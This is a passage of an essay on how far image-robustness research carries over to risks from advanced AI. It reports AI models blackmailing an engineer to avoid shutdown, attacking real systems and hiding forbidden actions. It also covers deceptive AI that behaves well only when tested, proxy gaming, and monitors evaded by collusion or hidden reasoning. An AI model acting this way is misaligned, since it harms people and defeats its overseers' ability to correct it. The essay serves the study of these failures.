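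Another commenter, shash42, argued that the correlations reflect the history of AI more than the tests themselves. Newer models may be more capable and also have had more safety work, so capability and safety could rise together even if neither caused the other. Someone could also lower a correlation by choosing which models to include. In reply, adamk accepted that the correlations do not establish a causal link and may not hold for future models, but defended them as a starting point for predicting which problems will persist. That seems a fair use of them, as long as nobody treats a high correlation as proof that a problem will disappear.

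A high correlation with capabilities also does not make a problem unimportant. Companies deploy the models they have now, and better vision in a later model will not prevent a car from misreading a construction zone this year. The correlation is more useful for deciding who should work on a problem. If car makers and AI companies will improve a skill anyway, a small safety field can do more by working on other problems. adamk and colleagues also acknowledged that a test may correlate with capabilities because it fails to capture the property that people worry about. ImageNet-A may be such a test, since it contains nothing resembling a Black Swan.

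In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, an engineer noted the course's advice to keep capabilities externalities small, but thought that making image classifiers robust to adversarial examples was not fundamentally different from making them better classifiers. Thomas Woodside replied that adversarial robustness and general capabilities are anticorrelated, because robust models tend to be less accurate.

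Woodside's answer fits the PGD result and is a good defence of research on attacks. It does not cover the course's lecture on Black Swan robustness, which relies on ImageNet-A and Adversarial NLI. The later correlations on those two tests support the reviewer. Making a model resistant to attack lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a company has to accept a worse product in return. This trade-off makes the work less likely to speed up capabilities, but also less likely to happen without outside pressure.

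### Have the tests become too familiar?

All of this evidence depends on the test pictures still being unlike the training data, which is often untrue for models trained on web images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web images, for the kinds of damage used in ImageNet-C, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression. A model that handles fog well may therefore have learned to generalise, or it may have been trained on many foggy pictures.

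The team designed six new distortions that should be rare even on the web. They include rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, breaking it into bent vertical lines, and covering it with stickers or geometric shapes. On a statistical measure of distance between sets of images, the new set was about 70 units from LAION, while ImageNet-C was about 40. The measure is rough and depends on a CLIP-trained network to describe the images, but it agrees with the results of the search.

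Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on the new pictures, which fall into 16 broad classes such as bird or boat. The pictures revealed large differences between models that had similarly high scores on ImageNet-C. Among nine models pre-trained on LAION data, the standard deviation of scores was about 27 percentage points, compared with an average of about 10 on other tests of distribution shift. The set was also difficult for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024.

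The team also showed the distorted pictures to 19 students in a laboratory, for 2.5 seconds each, and recorded 11,400 answers. The best models matched or beat the best of the students. This is the strongest evidence that some models have become better at generalising to unfamiliar damage, because the distortions were chosen to be rare and the models are less likely to have simply seen them in training. The team deliberately included distortions that people also find hard, so matching people on this test is not quite the same as matching them on fog or line drawings. The wide spread of scores suggests that training on web data does not produce this ability by itself.

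The results for renditions are less encouraging. Hendrycks's team could not tell whether the Instagram-trained model generalised to art or had already seen it in training. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this directly with CLIP. They sorted LAION images into about 57 million natural photographs and about 16 million renditions. They trained some CLIP models only on photographs and others on equally large random samples of LAION, of which roughly 8% to 14% were renditions.

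The models trained only on photographs did substantially worse on renditions at every training size tested, so adding more photographs did not make up for the lack of art. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise from photographs to art therefore came from training on art.

For someone using a model, this may not matter. If web data contains enough fog and cartoons, the model will handle both. The roadmap recommended finding or creating unusual data, on the grounds that experience with strange situations makes a system more robust. But collecting broader data is also one of the main ways companies make models more capable, so this remedy is hard to reconcile with the center's rule. It also works only for events that someone has already recorded or thought to simulate. Ordinary progress now seems to largely reduce the problems posed by common corruptions and renditions, but neither the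 correlations nor the newer tests show that it does the same for unprecedented events.

The Center for AI Safety's own research has moved away from the image tests. Its list of papers includes two by Hendrycks and others, from 2019 and 2020, on how pre-training improves robustness, followed by work on renditions and augmentation up to PixMix in December 2021. The papers it labels "robustness" from 2023 onwards cover attacks, jailbreaks, rule-following and safeguards, and none covers distribution shift in images. The change began before Ren and colleagues published their correlations, and the center gives no reason for it.

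## Does the argument carry over to risks from advanced AI?

Hendrycks narrowed his account of robustness before the center's list of papers changed. In 2022 he co-wrote two texts that revisited the roadmap's problems in light of existential risk, meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Both texts gave more emphasis to attackers and less to rare events than the roadmap had.

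In an appendix to the roadmap, Hendrycks and colleagues rated the importance of each problem from one to three. A two meant that progress would directly reduce the risk of a potential permanent catastrophe, and a three meant the same for "more plausible" permanent catastrophes. They gave twos to adversarial robustness and to Black Swans and tail risks. They gave threes to all the monitoring problems and to two alignment problems, learning human values and preventing proxy gaming. Although robustness was one of the roadmap's four areas, it ranked below monitoring in these ratings, which they called a rough sketch.

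Hendrycks and a co-author posted *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022) on the Effective Altruism Forum, explaining that much of the roadmap's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The post still describes robustness in terms of "abnormal, unforeseen, unusual, highly impactful, or adversarial events". But the only problem it lists there is adversarial robustness, which it now rates three for importance. It puts unexpected rare events under monitoring, as something for anomaly detectors to catch rather than for the system to withstand. The post's section on robustness gives no reason for the change.

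The other text, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, is less consistent. Hendrycks and Mazeika still include unusual situations and Black Swans in their definition of robustness, but their appendix of research problems starts with adversarial robustness and puts rare events under anomaly detection. They also suggest that much of safety research would fit into transparency, machine ethics and AI security, which is about coping with adversaries.

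Hendrycks and Mazeika do explain why advanced AI would need more reliability than ordinary engineering provides. Most industries can stop at some acceptable level of risk, but nobody can recover from an existential catastrophe, so even one is too many. Suppose, very simply, that such catastrophes strike at a constant average rate $\lambda$. The expected time until the first one is

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

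One more nine of reliability divides $\lambda$ by ten, so civilisation lasts ten times as long on average. The next nine multiplies the time by ten again, which is why Hendrycks sees no steeply diminishing returns. This is a good argument for making dangerous systems very reliable, but it doesn't show that research on image classifiers will do that.

### Proxy gaming

Hendrycks connects robustness to advanced AI mainly through proxy gaming, in which a system scores well on a measurable stand-in for a goal but fails at the goal itself. One example in the roadmap is a story about a governor of Delhi who offered a bounty for dead cobras and found that people had started breeding them. Another is an AI agent in a boat-racing game that earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats.

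Nobody can write human values down as a formula, so developers might train one AI model to score actions by how good they are for people, and train another to act so as to score highly. The scoring model is a proxy, and like any learned model it makes mistakes. Let $U(a)$ be the true value of an action $a$, and $\varepsilon(a)$ the proxy's error. The acting system then chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\,\bigl[\,U(a) + \varepsilon(a)\,\bigr]$$

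A search for actions that score well on a proxy favors those the proxy badly overrates. A proxy that is accurate on average can still fail, because the search may need to find only one large error. An attacker searches in much the same way for an image that a classifier gets wrong, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues say that a proxy must become adversarially robust. If the proxy becomes hard enough to game, the easiest way to score well may be to do what people wanted.

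This part of the argument carries over well because the mechanism is the same in both cases, but it supports only the research on attacks. Fog and cartoons aren't chosen to expose a model's worst mistake. Distribution shift is relevant in one way, because a hard search tends to push a proxy towards actions unlike any in its training data. But high average accuracy on 15 kinds of image damage is weak evidence of how accurate a proxy will be on the actions such a search finds.

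Even research on attacks has to be extended to apply to advanced AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that a system gaming a proxy can make larger changes than image researchers usually allow an attacker, and that there may be no person present to notice anything odd. In the forum post, Hendrycks still defends studying images because attacks on vision models were then much stronger than attacks on text models, so they gave a better preview of what a powerful optimizer could do.

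The same post includes criticisms, which its authors do not necessarily accept. One is that little knowledge seemed to pass between work on images and work on text. A stranger one is that two intelligent systems able to reason about each other would collude, making a proxy's defences irrelevant. The problem would then be the proxy's goals rather than its robustness.

AI systems that monitor other AI systems share the weakness of proxies, because a system inclined to misbehave benefits from finding what its monitor misses. SLEIGHT-Bench, which Anthropic listed among its alignment research in May 2026, is a collection of evasive transcripts that exploit blind spots in leading monitoring systems.

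The Center for AI Safety kept this part of the case. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside recommend research on the adversarial robustness of proxy models as one defence against AI systems that escape human control. Hendrycks's textbook also introduces robustness through proxies and the ways systems game them. The center's SafeBench competition, which offered prizes for new safety tests, had a robustness category. The center has also published papers on attacks and jailbreaks since 2023.

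### Goal misgeneralization

Distribution shift itself is more directly connected to advanced AI. In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even with well-chosen objectives, Black Swans could cause systems to "misgeneralize and pursue incorrect goals". The roadmap's flight-booking assistant makes the same kind of error, acting competently but wrongly.

The standard demonstrations come from simple games. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese in a maze. According to *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and when it was somewhere else, the mouse still went to that corner. Langosco and colleagues saw the same thing in CoinRun, a platform game where the coin was always at the far end of the level during training. After they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

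The mouse could still solve mazes, and the runner could still get past obstacles. Reaching the cheese and reaching the corner had earned the same reward throughout training, so more mazes of the same kind would not have distinguished the two goals. Reweighting the training examples, the statistical remedy in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, would not have helped either, because none of the examples had the cheese anywhere but the corner.

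Pursuing the wrong goal is a worse problem than misreading a foggy photograph, and greater capability is less likely to fix it. For example, if a mouse has learned to head for the wrong corner of a maze, getting better at mazes only gets it there sooner. Ren and colleagues found that robustness on ImageNet-A correlates with capability, but that finding is about competence, so it doesn't show that more capable systems will pursue the right goals.

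As with the cheese, examples of good behaviour do not always determine what a language model learns from them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values if they were first trained on different documents about how a model should behave.

### Safety training in new situations

The clearest recent evidence about distribution shift in advanced models comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, some models blackmailed an engineer when faced with imminent shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the behaviour largely to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations with a user, while in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with software tools.

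Kutasov and colleagues also considered whether training had accidentally rewarded the misbehaviour, or whether it had spread from training meant to improve capabilities, but the evidence favoured the gap. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model was treating the situation as the start of a dramatic story and falling back on how AIs behave in science fiction.

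The researchers then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each copy misbehaved on average across dilemmas about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training material | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
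| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The result in the last row is surprising. In that material, a person has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so it looks much less like the test than the other sets do, yet it matched the best of them with 28 times less data. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the team left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate went back up to 19%.

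Another drawback of training on dilemmas like those in the test was that it improved the test scores but not the results of separate, broader audits. The model trained on advice did best overall on an older version of those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

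Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the ImageNet-C corruptions for much the same reason. Training Claude on a test could also hide a dangerous tendency the test was meant to reveal.

The remedy, though, has no real counterpart in the image work. AugMix trains a network on more kinds of distorted cat pictures, without any explanation of why the animal is a cat. Kutasov and colleagues got their best results by having the model explain why one action was better than another, or by training it on richer descriptions of Claude's character. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

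These experiments mainly used small and mid-sized models, all older than Anthropic's current ones, and the tests covered only a few kinds of wrongdoing. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test, and that they do not fully understand why some of their methods work.

Other Anthropic research offers evidence on both sides. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the problem also occurs outside fictional dilemmas.

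*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents devised training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer automated audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the team chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. The results therefore show that a fix for a known failure can work on new tests of that failure, but not that it would prevent a failure nobody has thought to measure.

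### Is this robustness or alignment?

The engineer who reviewed the course asked why a model whose goals carried over robustly from training to use would not be aligned. The reviewer added that if its goals had been wrong from the start, the problem must have been how to set goals. The reviewer thought most of ML safety came down to "objective robustness failure", and used the term for the mouse, the racing boat and even a classifier that fails on new pictures of cats.

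Alignment and robustness are different. The racing boat pursued its score, and a version that did the same in every new game would have very robust goals but still be useless for racing. A system needs the right goal and also needs to keep it when circumstances change. Keeping the goal is part of alignment but is also naturally called robustness, so the reviewer was right that the two overlap.

In his forum post, Hendrycks distinguishes robustness from alignment by the source of the hazard. Robustness concerns hazards "from sources other than the model itself", while alignment concerns models that pursue the wrong goals, either explicitly or in practice. By this definition, the mouse is an alignment failure, even though a distribution shift exposed it, and so is a model that turns to blackmail when it gets tools. The roadmap had put competent errors under robustness. The newer distinction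 is clearer, but it excludes the most worrying effects of distribution shift from robustness.

Some of the concern with rare events also moved to alignment, where the post places moral decision-making. It recommends teaching models about lasting values such as wellbeing, because these will stay relevant "even under extreme world changes", while a person's taste in book summaries might not. It adds that if there is one place to ensure robustness, it is moral decision-making.

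There are good reasons to doubt that the same methods work on both sides of the line, which makes it more important where the line falls. Hendrycks's image tests had known right answers, since a cat in fog is still a cat. Blackmail is easy to label too, but in a new kind of situation thoughtful people might disagree about what an AI should do, and then there would be no agreed answer to measure accuracy against. The roadmap covers this difficulty under alignment, where it calls for systems that could help people work out what they value.

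A capable system may also understand a new situation and still act badly. Kutasov and colleagues quote a model reasoning that using an engineer's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", before deciding that its mission came first. The model had already recognised the situation, so better recognition would not have helped the engineer. Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar point in 2021, observing that sociopaths can be intelligent and morally aware without being inclined to act morally.

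Deception is even further removed from the image tests. ImageNet-A can expose a classifier's weaknesses because the classifier doesn't detect that it is being tested. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare a deceptive AI to the Volkswagen cars that reduced their emissions only during testing. Such a system would distinguish tests from normal use, and behave well in tests and badly otherwise. The distribution shift between the two would be its cue to change behavior, and better perception would only help it recognize that cue.

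Thomas Woodside defends the course by arguing that image techniques can provide insight into general robustness. His argument is easiest to accept for proxy gaming and hardest to accept here. Good behaviour in today's models also doesn't show that future models will be safe. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thought most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Lindsey gives one reason such problems could become harder to see. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor a model by reading what it writes may miss more of what it is doing. His team responds by inspecting the model's internal activity, which the roadmap would class as monitoring.
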